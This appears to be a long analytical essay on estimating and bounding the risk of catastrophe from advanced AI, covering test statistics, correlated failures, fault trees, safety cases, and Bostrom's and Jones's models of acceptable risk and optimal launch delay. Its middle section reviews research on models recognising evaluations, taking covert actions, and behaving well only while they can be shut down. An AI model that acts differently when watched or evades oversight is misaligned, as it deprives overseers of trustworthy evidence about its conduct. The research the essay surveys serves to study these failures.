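A low risk at each launch can add up to a high risk over many launches. If each of 100 independent launches has a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. To keep the total at or below 1 per cent, developers could limit the risk of each launch to 1 in 10,000. That limit works even if the launches are not independent, because the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

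It also means that the total can rise while the rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that self-driving vehicles in the United States had 9.4 incidents involving injury or damage per million miles in 2024, and 5.4 in 2025. But they drove about 3.3 times as far in 2025, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. The cars may still have reduced injuries overall, because many of those miles presumably replaced human driving, which injures more people per mile. A new superintelligence that adds to the risk of extinction offsets that added risk only if it also removes a comparable one.

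A different problem is that copies of a system may all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 copies of a medical system each have a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake on any given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten copies fail each day, and more than thirty practically never fail on the same day. But copies of one model share the same learned parameters, so they may share the same flaw. If something triggers that flaw on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 copies fail on that day and none fail on the other 99, which still averages ten failures a day.

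Shared flaws also make a clean record less informative. If 30,000 copies run without trouble for one year, the islanders have their 30,000 system-years. But for a flaw that would strike every copy at once, they have only one year of evidence, and the exact 95 per cent upper bound on its annual chance is 95 per cent, which is not reassuring. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new danger from self-driving cars. Waymo's 271 million miles provide only about six years of evidence about an attack that would take over its whole fleet, because its driverless service opened to the public in 2020.

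### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that future trials will be like past ones. In IIHS's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent above, though the sample there was small. The cities in Waymo's comparison get hardly any snow, and the human figures leave out freeways, so an assessor can't use that comparison to judge how the cars would cope with a blizzard on a freeway.

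Unlike a car, a language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits Needham and colleagues with introducing the term in 2025, when they showed that leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) confirm that leading models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, but find that the results depend on how researchers test for this. Which model wrote the transcripts of ordinary use accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance in the measurements, and could change which models ranked as most aware. A prompt chosen because it worked well on one model could leave another scoring near chance. A low score may therefore result from a poorly suited prompt,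 so assessors shouldn't treat it as proof that a model can't recognise tests.

Developers also count how often a model says it suspects it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. That figure is better read as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often identified the tests as tests.

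The evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that altering this awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. However, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

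Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from the models learning to recognise the test.

Suppose a model passes 30,000 tests, but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests and would behave well in those however it behaved elsewhere. Only the other 3,000 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on the chance of misbehaviour there rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, passing them all sets no upper bound on that chance.

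### When the calculation may be wrong

Where there are too few trials, experts can try to calculate the risk from theory instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory might be false, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made an arithmetical mistake. The full probability is

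P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument.

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists have quoted extremely small probabilities for such dangers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions an Oxford talk in which a speaker named Mangano gave figures below 10^−40. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is flawed, and a 1 in a million chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about 1 in a billion, which is 10^31 times a calculated risk of 10^−40, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Refining the calculation to 10^−50 would leave the total practically unchanged.

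For superintelligence, both chances could be much higher. Suppose a developer calculates a 1 in a million risk of catastrophe. An assessor thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the safety argument is flawed, and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. Her estimate of the total risk is then about 0.5 per cent, roughly 5,000 times the developer's figure. To bring it below 1 in 10,000 while keeping the 5 per cent figure, she would have to put the chance of a flaw below 1 in 500. Few arguments about an untried technology justify that much confidence.

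Under the formula, how much a flaw in an argument matters depends on what would probably happen without the argument, so not every flaw is a sign of danger. A bridge usually stays up even if an engineer finds a mistake in its calculations, because its builders allowed a margin. For superintelligence, the survey estimates are too far apart to settle how likely a catastrophe would be, but hardly any of them would make the chance negligible.

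### Could preventing small failures make the large one worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that patching a system after every small failure may raise the risk of a catastrophic one. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling eventually, so if she gets it, the fall will kill her instead of breaking a bone.

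Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is sure to happen. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. Third, safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be at that first failure. Fourth, we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. If all four are true, we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't help the instruments become more dangerous.

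Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. The philosophers reply that safety always depends on fallible people and devices. They add that near-perfect safety requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI's power to protect grew as fast as its power to harm, a brief lapse would eventually come, and it would do more harm the later it came.

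The argument holds even if it is quite uncertain that the system will fail. Suppose that without safety measures the islanders' system fails in year 5 and kills 100 people, and the survivors abandon it. With the measures, it keeps growing until year 20, when a failure would kill 5,000. Judged by those deaths alone, the measures are worthwhile only if they give the islanders a better than 98 per cent chance of avoiding the later failure.

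But this leaves out the good the system does in the meantime. If it averts 90 deaths a year, it saves 1,350 lives over another fifteen years, and the required chance falls to 71 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues answer that a powerful AI could bring new horrors as well as cures, so counting on a net benefit is speculative. That is fair, but it is a reason to estimate both the harm AI causes and the harm it prevents, rather than leave one out.

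The argument is weaker on what happens after a small failure. Developers may repair the fault and carry on, just as a climber who breaks her ankle may try again next year. The small failure would then have killed people without preventing the large one. The pauses after the 2026 incidents suggest that small failures do slow developers down, although OpenAI soon resumed training.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a case in which larger disasters will come anyway. A terrorist plans to bomb a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. We should obviously save it, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. They agree, but doubt that an AI catastrophe is as certain as the later bombings. They add that an AI that looks safer might attract more money and make the catastrophe happen sooner.

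Others would try to limit the damage when a failure comes, like a net under the climber. The philosophers think this runs into the same human weaknesses as prevention, and that no measure can undo deaths. It could also make the timing of failure more variable, and late failures might then add more harm than early ones avoid. They accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, since they make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. A firm limit on how powerful a system may become avoids their argument more directly, because it stops the climb.

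The argument is a useful warning about clean records, even for someone who rejects its conclusion. A developer who fixes every small fault will build up a long clean record, and may then feel entitled to give the system more power. But the rule of three bounds only the risk of the system that produced the record, and that system is less powerful than the one about to run.

### What can tighten the bound

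Near misses provide evidence sooner than disasters because they happen more often. Suppose an assessor knew that one near miss in 1,000 turns into a catastrophe, and saw a near miss about once every ten system-years. The annual risk would be about 1 in 10,000, and she could estimate it from the 30 or so near misses in 300 system-years. She would otherwise need 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. However, nobody can observe what fraction of near misses turn into a catastrophe that has never happened.

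Near misses are also hard to count consistently. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles from a database that includes near misses, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. It warns that the two rates are hard to compare because police never hear of most near misses, and because the incidents come from several places but the miles come only from California. Companies may also have reason to play down near misses. The safety specialist Phil Koopman says in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that overall safety figures can serve as public relations, minimising unusual cases and minor incidents.

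A fault tree makes better use of limited testing. It is a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a system attempts something dangerous, that its monitor misses the attempt, and that the off-switch then fails. If 300 clean trials bound each of the first two chances at 1 in 100, and 30 clean trials bound the third at 1 in 10, the combined bound is 1 in 100,000. Reaching the same bound by testing for the catastrophe directly would take 300,000 clean trials instead of 630. The combined bound is slightly less certain, because three 95 per cent bounds are only guaranteed to all hold at least 85 per cent of the time.

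The saving is real only if each test reproduces the situation in which the earlier safeguards have already failed. If a single flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating all three safeguards at once, the true risk is at least 100 times the figure from the tree. Before multiplying the failure probabilities, assessors should look for shared causes, such as a monitor built from the same model as the system it monitors.

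A safety case sets out the whole argument that a system is safe enough, with the evidence for each step, so that outsiders can look for gaps. Waymo uses one to decide whether its software is ready for the road, and uses crash figures as a check afterwards. Regulators could also make a safety case a condition of approval. Much of the evidence has to be expert judgement, which is also true outside AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that there were no large statistical trials to draw on before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* either.

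Ord and colleagues' formula applies to safety cases as well as calculations. Independent reviewers can lower the chance of an undetected flaw, and a second argument that doesn't share the first's assumptions can lower it further. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100. Using two teams helps much less if both rely on the same test results.

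Developers can also release a system in stages, so that early failures affect few people. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that governments revise as evidence comes in. Waymo first offered driverless rides to the public only in Phoenix. It added San Francisco two years later, Los Angeles a year after that, and then Austin on a small scale. At each step it could compare its crashes with those of local drivers before putting more people at risk.

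This works well for harms that grow in proportion to use, but less well for a fault that appears only when a million copies interact. It fails against a system that behaves well while people can still shut it down, since such a system would pass every early stage.

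## Calculating the highest acceptable risk

An assessor who has a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is also needs to know how likely it can be before building superintelligence does more harm than good. This threshold is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building and not building are equally good.

Suppose that not building is worth *V*₀, a successful launch is worth *V*₁, and everyone's death is worth nothing. A launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone is then worth (1 − *x*) × *V*₁, which equals *V*₀ when

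*x* = 1 − *V*₀/*V*₁.

If success is worth twice as much as not building, the break-even risk is 50 per cent. The two best-known calculations both take this form. Bostrom measures value in years of life. The economist Charles Jones measures it in welfare, which depends on how much people consume and how long they live.

### Forty years or 1,400

In Bostrom's simplest model, people can launch a superintelligence immediately or never. If they never do, they live another 40 years on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. If the launch succeeds, they live another 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

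(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

Even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 people already have.

The general version uses hazard rates. Let *m*₀ be the yearly hazard of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life in each case. Since average remaining life at a constant hazard *m* is 1/*m*, launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

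*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom gives these break-even risks:

| Remaining life after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row assumes success adds only 20 years of life, so the limit depends heavily on whether superintelligence would cure ageing. An assessor who gives a cure a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise expects 20 extra years, would calculate average life after success as 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 60 = 194 years. Her break-even risk is 79 per cent. But 140 of those 194 years come from the 10 per cent chance of a cure, which is the input she knows least about.

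The break-even risk also falls if later years count for less. Bostrom's more elaborate models often discount the future at 3 per cent a year, which makes a year of life a century from now worth about 5 per cent of a year now. Adding 3 per cent to both hazard rates in the simple formula lowers the break-even risk from 97 to 44 per cent. With only 20 extra years of life, it falls from 33 to 15 per cent.

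People may also value each extra year less the more years they already expect. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Using a moderate estimate from health economics, he assumes that doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 50 to 40 per cent for a doubled lifespan, but only from 97 to 93 per cent for 1,400 years, because the gain is still enormous.

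### Why 97 per cent is not a recommendation

As Bostrom told his critics, the model does not show what risk is acceptable. When he posted the paper online, he also advised readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

The model compares only two options, launching now and never launching. If the risk is below the break-even level, launching now is better than never launching, but a third option, such as launching later, may be better than both. Similarly, a heart patient might prefer an operation with a 90 per cent death rate to no operation at all, but she would still wait a month for a surgeon with a death rate of 20 per cent.

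The model also leaves out everyone not yet born. One reader objected that the same reasoning would have led any earlier generation to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. If people in 1800 had found a potion with a 10 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 90 per cent chance of killing them all, the formula would have favoured drinking it. Most of us are glad they didn't have that choice. The result depends heavily on whose losses are counted, though the objection doesn't show an error in the arithmetic.

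Another reader complained that the analysis ignores the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform it. That is a reasonable use for the model. For example, it shows that someone who opposes a launch with a 30 per cent risk of extinction needs a reason besides the life expectancy of people now alive, unless she doubts that the launch would greatly lengthen lives.

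Bostrom goes further and suggests that the tolerable chance of a *misaligned* superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) could plausibly be as high as 100 per cent on his assumptions, because it might not kill everyone. This is harder to accept, since the survivors would need the long, good lives that the formula assumes, and a system with hostile goals might not provide them. The formula also requires both quality weights to be positive, so it excludes any future that people would find worse than death.

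### Risking everyone for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones first considers an AI that would raise economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He asks how large a risk a planner who wants to maximise total welfare should accept.

The highest acceptable risk depends on diminishing marginal utility: the richer people are, the less an extra dollar benefits them. A hundred dollars may feed a poor family for weeks, while a millionaire would hardly notice it. Economists use a number called gamma (γ) to measure how quickly this benefit falls as consumption rises. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3.

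To compare money with survival, Jones also needs the value of a year of life. He takes $250,000 as typical for the United States, about six times average consumption of $40,000 a year. If we set today's consumption at 1 and gamma at 2, a year with consumption *c* is worth 7 − 1/*c*. A year at today's consumption is worth 6, a year at twice that is worth 6.5, and no amount of wealth can raise the value above 7.

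The planner adds up these scores over all future years. Jones discounts later years at 1 per cent a year after allowing for births, and a mortality rate of 1 per cent adds another 1 per cent, making 2 per cent in all. With consumption growing at a rate *g*, the total per person alive today is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + *g*):

- without AI, 350 − 1/0.04 = 325;
- with AI and 10 per cent growth, 350 − 1/0.12 ≈ 341.7.

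The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Jones's main results are as follows:

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The most surprising column is the one for infinite consumption, where AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once. If gamma is 2, the limit is 7.1 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for 10 per cent growth. The difference is small because ordinary growth doubles consumption every 35 years, which brings the total to 325 without AI. Infinite consumption raises it only to 350, and 10 per cent growth provides two-thirds of that gain.

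When gamma is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and a planner offered infinite consumption should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economic literature uses values above 1. Choosing 1.01 rather than 2 changes the highest acceptable risk for 10 per cent growth by a factor of seven, so a policy that depended on that choice would be hard to defend.

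Whether the surveyed researchers' median risk estimate of 5 per cent is acceptable depends on gamma. The estimate is well below the limit when gamma is 1.01, almost exactly at the limit when gamma is 2, and well above it when gamma is 3.

Jones also notes that poor people have more reason to gamble on growth than rich people, since they gain more from extra consumption. With gamma at 2, his formula gives a limit of 10 per cent for someone who consumes half the average and 2.4 per cent for someone who consumes twice the average. These figures assume that both share equally in the growth, which is far from guaranteed.

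### Why longer life moves the limit further than wealth

Halving mortality raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 per cent when gamma is 2. More wealth can raise the value of a year of life only from 6 points towards 7, but an extra year adds at least 6 points. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units", because both change how long people live. If AI halved mortality but did not increase growth, the highest acceptable risk would still be about 26 per cent.

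However, this result depends on Jones's simplifying assumption that people face the same 1 per cent risk of death every year, whatever their age. Halving that risk doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. By the rule of thumb used earlier, halving real mortality at every age adds only about eight years. If life expectancy in Jones's model rises from 100 to only 108 years, the limit at gamma 2 falls from 29 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. On this reckoning, a cure for ageing might justify a one-in-four risk of extinction, but cures for cancer and heart disease would not, even if they halved mortality.

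With Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, Jones's formula gives a highest acceptable risk of about 50 per cent when gamma is 2. Most of the gap between this and Bostrom's 97 per cent comes from Jones's discounting and longer baseline lifespan.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit. Jones lowers the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent. With infinite consumption, a gamma of 2 and no change in mortality, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because the future that extinction would destroy is valued more. But if AI also halves mortality, the limit rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because the benefits of longer lives to many future generations also count for more.

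The second result depends on longer lives leading to a larger population. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time, so a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. But if people had half as many children because they lived twice as long, the population would stay the same. The planner would then gain nothing in total and should accept no risk.

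Heavy discounting can also favor outcomes that few people would consider good for humanity. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that with a positive discount rate, early gains from growth may outweigh later extinction, even if it is certain. With Jones's original numbers and gamma 2, infinite consumption followed by certain extinction is better than never building AI, as long as extinction is more than about 132 years away.

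### Is extinction worse than the same number of deaths?

Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference, and says that this could lower the highest acceptable risk.

If an assessor considers extinction *k* times as bad as the model does, the break-even risk falls by a factor of *k*. Counting it as ten times as bad lowers Jones's 29 per cent to 2.9 per cent and Bostrom's 97 per cent to 9.7 per cent. An assessor who cares about humanity's survival for its own sake therefore needs to decide roughly how much she cares, because she can't calculate a limit from a vague preference.

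### Growth without AI, and risk that builds up

Jones also has a simpler model in which the risk depends on how long people use the AI. They should use it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. The value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, they should stop when it reaches 10.

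If gamma is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If gamma is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio is only 5, already below 6, so they should never switch the AI on. At gamma 1, a one-point difference in yearly risk therefore changes the answer from 40 years of use to none, and nobody could hope to measure that difference in advance.

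In this simpler model, growth stops when people turn the AI off. Bostrom mentions an extension by Tom Houlden (2024) that adds growth without AI and lets people improve safety by pausing or investing. Growth without AI weakens the case for taking the risk, because people will get some of the extra wealth anyway. In Jones's main model, the limit at gamma 2 is 12.2 per cent if consumption would otherwise stand still, but falls to 4.9 per cent with the 2 per cent growth that Jones expects without AI. Houlden's other addition gives people an alternative to accepting or rejecting the present risk, because they can make the AI safer.

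### What it is worth paying to lower the risk

A risk below the break-even point may still be worth reducing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Removing a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, that is 5 to 6 per cent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP.

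How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's main example assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. From these inputs he calculates that it is best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

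These results, from the March 2025 version of the paper, are hard to reconcile with its dollar figures. In the main example, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The mismatch seems to arise because the model compares ten years of spending with the value of a single year's consumption.

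If each of the ten years counts in full, the best course in the main example is to spend nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above about 2.5 per cent, and at the survey median of 5 per cent the best amount is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. So there is still a case for heavy spending for someone who accepts the median researcher's estimate. For someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, that case holds only if the money buys more safety than Jones assumes or future generations also count. Jones told Dave Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

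### Which inputs move the limit

The table changes one input at a time. Some results come directly from Bostrom and Jones, and the rest come from putting new inputs into their formulas. Unless otherwise noted, Jones's results assume a gamma of 2, 10 per cent growth and no change in mortality.

| Model | Input | Change | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Remaining life after success | 1,400 years to 60 | 97% to 33% |
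| Bostrom | Quality of life after success, with 60 years left | Same as now to twice as good | 33% to 67% |
| Bostrom | Yearly discount on later years | None to 3% | 97% to 44% |
| Bostrom | Value of each extra year | Constant to moderately diminishing | 97% to 93% |
| Jones | Gamma | 2 to 1.01 | 4.9% to 35% |
| Jones | Gamma | 2 to 3 | 4.9% to 1.9% |
| Jones | Consumption with AI | 10% growth to infinite | 4.9% to 7.1% |
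| Jones | Growth without AI | 2% to none | 4.9% to 12.2% |
| Jones | Mortality with AI | Unchanged to halved | 4.9% to 29% |
| Jones | Years of life gained by halving mortality | 100 to 8 | 29% to 8.5% |
| Jones | Discount rate, with infinite consumption | 1% to −0.45% | 7.1% to 3.1% |
| Jones | Discount rate, with infinite consumption and mortality halved | 1% to −0.45% | 30% to 91% |
| Both | Badness of extinction | Ten times as great | One-tenth of the original limit |

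## Calculating whether waiting is worth its cost

An assessor can use a break-even risk to compare launching now with never launching. But most people who want a delay would launch after some years of safety research, so she also has to work out how long it is worth waiting.

Suppose a successful launch would end all death at once. About 62 million people, or 0.76 per cent of a world population of 8.2 billion, would then die during each year of waiting. If the launch has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, launching immediately would kill half of those 62 million on average, so a year's wait breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.38 percentage points. At a starting risk of 5 per cent, the wait has to lower the risk by 0.72 points to break even. Whether waiting is worthwhile therefore depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk, and for how long.

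### Risk that builds up and risk that comes in steps

McAleese's estimates used a distinction from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) between state risk, which builds up over time, and step risk, which comes with each advance. Waiting adds to state risk, and it reduces step risk only if people use the time to make the advance safer.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies the distinction to a single AI company. Running a model creates a state risk, because the longer it runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model creates a step risk, which depends on how far its abilities advance, not how fast. Gan notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) also separate risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress.

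Slowing down can therefore raise the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a company takes 18 months to reach superintelligence, with a state hazard of 0.5 per cent a month and step hazards that add up to 20 per cent. The total hazard is 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29, which gives a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−0.29)). If the company takes 36 months and does no extra safety research, the accumulated state hazard doubles to 0.18 and the chance rises to 32 per cent. If it uses the extra time to halve both hazards throughout the 36 months, the chance falls to 17 per cent.

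The simplest rule for the best launch date comes from Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). In Bostrom's summary, the best moment is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Let *h* be the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, and let *p* be the risk at launch. A year's wait lowers the chance of reaching the launch by a fraction *h*, but raises the chance that the launch succeeds, 1 − *p*. Waiting pays as long as the proportional rise is larger than *h*. If *p* shrinks at a steady rate *r*, the two are equal when

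*p* = *h*/(*h* + *r*).

For example, suppose safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, so that *r* = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year. People should then launch when the risk has fallen to about 0.9 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, that takes 38 years.

### A formula for the best wait

Bostrom asks the same question about the people alive today, so the danger of waiting is each person's own death instead of humanity's extinction, and that is much more likely in any given year. Putting his yearly risk of death of 1/40 into Binder's condition raises the acceptable risk at launch from 0.9 to 19 per cent.

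His own formula also counts the years people live before the launch. As before, *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. The risk at launch starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at the rate *r*. If the launch comes after *t* years, people can expect to live

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

more years. The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest when

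*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls 10 per cent a year, the expression is 2.68 and the best wait is about 9.4 years, by which time the risk is just under 19 per cent. Waiting raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people alive today die before the launch. If the risk starts at 5 per cent instead, the expression is 0.27, so the best choice is to launch immediately.

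The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, 20 months of waiting removes nearly all of it. If it falls by only 1 per cent a year, too many people die during the wait for the little safety gained, and developers facing an initial risk of 50 per cent should launch at once.

In Bostrom's more elaborate versions of the calculation, discounting later years at 3 per cent lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the centuries after a success count for less. If life after a success is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Even if that life were infinitely good, the wait would be 3.6 years, because waiting still improves the odds of reaching it.

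### Testing the death rate

The constant hazard of 1/40 a year overstates the deaths during a short wait. It implies about 205 million in the first year, more than three times the actual 62 million.

If we use the actual death rate of 0.76 per cent a year and keep the other inputs, the best wait roughly doubles, to 20 years, and the risk at launch falls to 6 per cent. But this overcorrects, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. If it stayed at 0.76 per cent, they would live another 132 years on average.

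A better test starts with an annual death rate of 0.76 per cent and raises it by 3.7 per cent a year, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years. The best wait is then about 15 years. About 1.1 billion people die during that wait, compared with 1.7 billion during the 9.4-year wait at Bostrom's constant rate.

The table compares the two death rates for a starting risk of 50 per cent. The figures are new calculations, not Bostrom's own results.

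| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, constant rate of 1/40 | Risk at launch | Best wait, rising rate | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 7.6 years | 46% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 17 years | 21% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 15 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 5.4 years | 1% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 2.2 years | 0.3% |

The change is proportionally larger when the starting risk is lower. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls 10 per cent a year, the best wait increases from eight months to more than eight years. With a starting risk of 5 per cent, launching at once is still best.

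Bostrom mentions the 170,000 daily deaths and uses the 1/40 rate in the same paper without reconciling them. He also tries other death rates, such as a doubling to 1/20 or a fall to 1/1,400 once the technology is ready. These versions show what would happen if mortality changed, but they don't test whether 1/40 is right today. In the comments on the paper, a reader who reprogrammed the model also kept the 1/40 rate, but found a mistake in one of the tables, which gives a wait of 14.3 years where the formula gives about 31.4.

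The correction changes the launch date more than it changes life expectancy. With the rising death rate and a starting risk of 50 per cent, waiting 15 years gives people about 1,093 more years on average, while waiting 9.4 years gives them 1,056. Both are far more than the 700 years they get from launching at once. Someone who cares only about people alive today therefore loses little by choosing a date a few years too early or too late.

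For the same reason, even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. The reader who reprogrammed the model assumed people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and yearly progress of 10 per cent, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and could still expect to live about 1,000 more years. If they would give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case he tried.

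### Going fast and stopping late

The calculation so far assumes that the risk falls at the same rate every year. Bostrom thinks safety research will speed up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that as researchers run out of easier problems.

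Suppose the risk is 50 per cent when the system is ready. It then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent a year after that. Under the original formula, people should launch after 16 months, when the risk is 25 per cent. If the risk had fallen at only 5 per cent a year from the start, they would have waited almost nine years and still launched at a higher risk, 32 per cent.

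If researchers learn most after the system exists, it may make sense to build it sooner. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers build the system quickly and then take more time before fully deploying it. In one of his scenarios, developers would normally need five years to build the system, but the best plan is to speed up and launch after 1.3 years.

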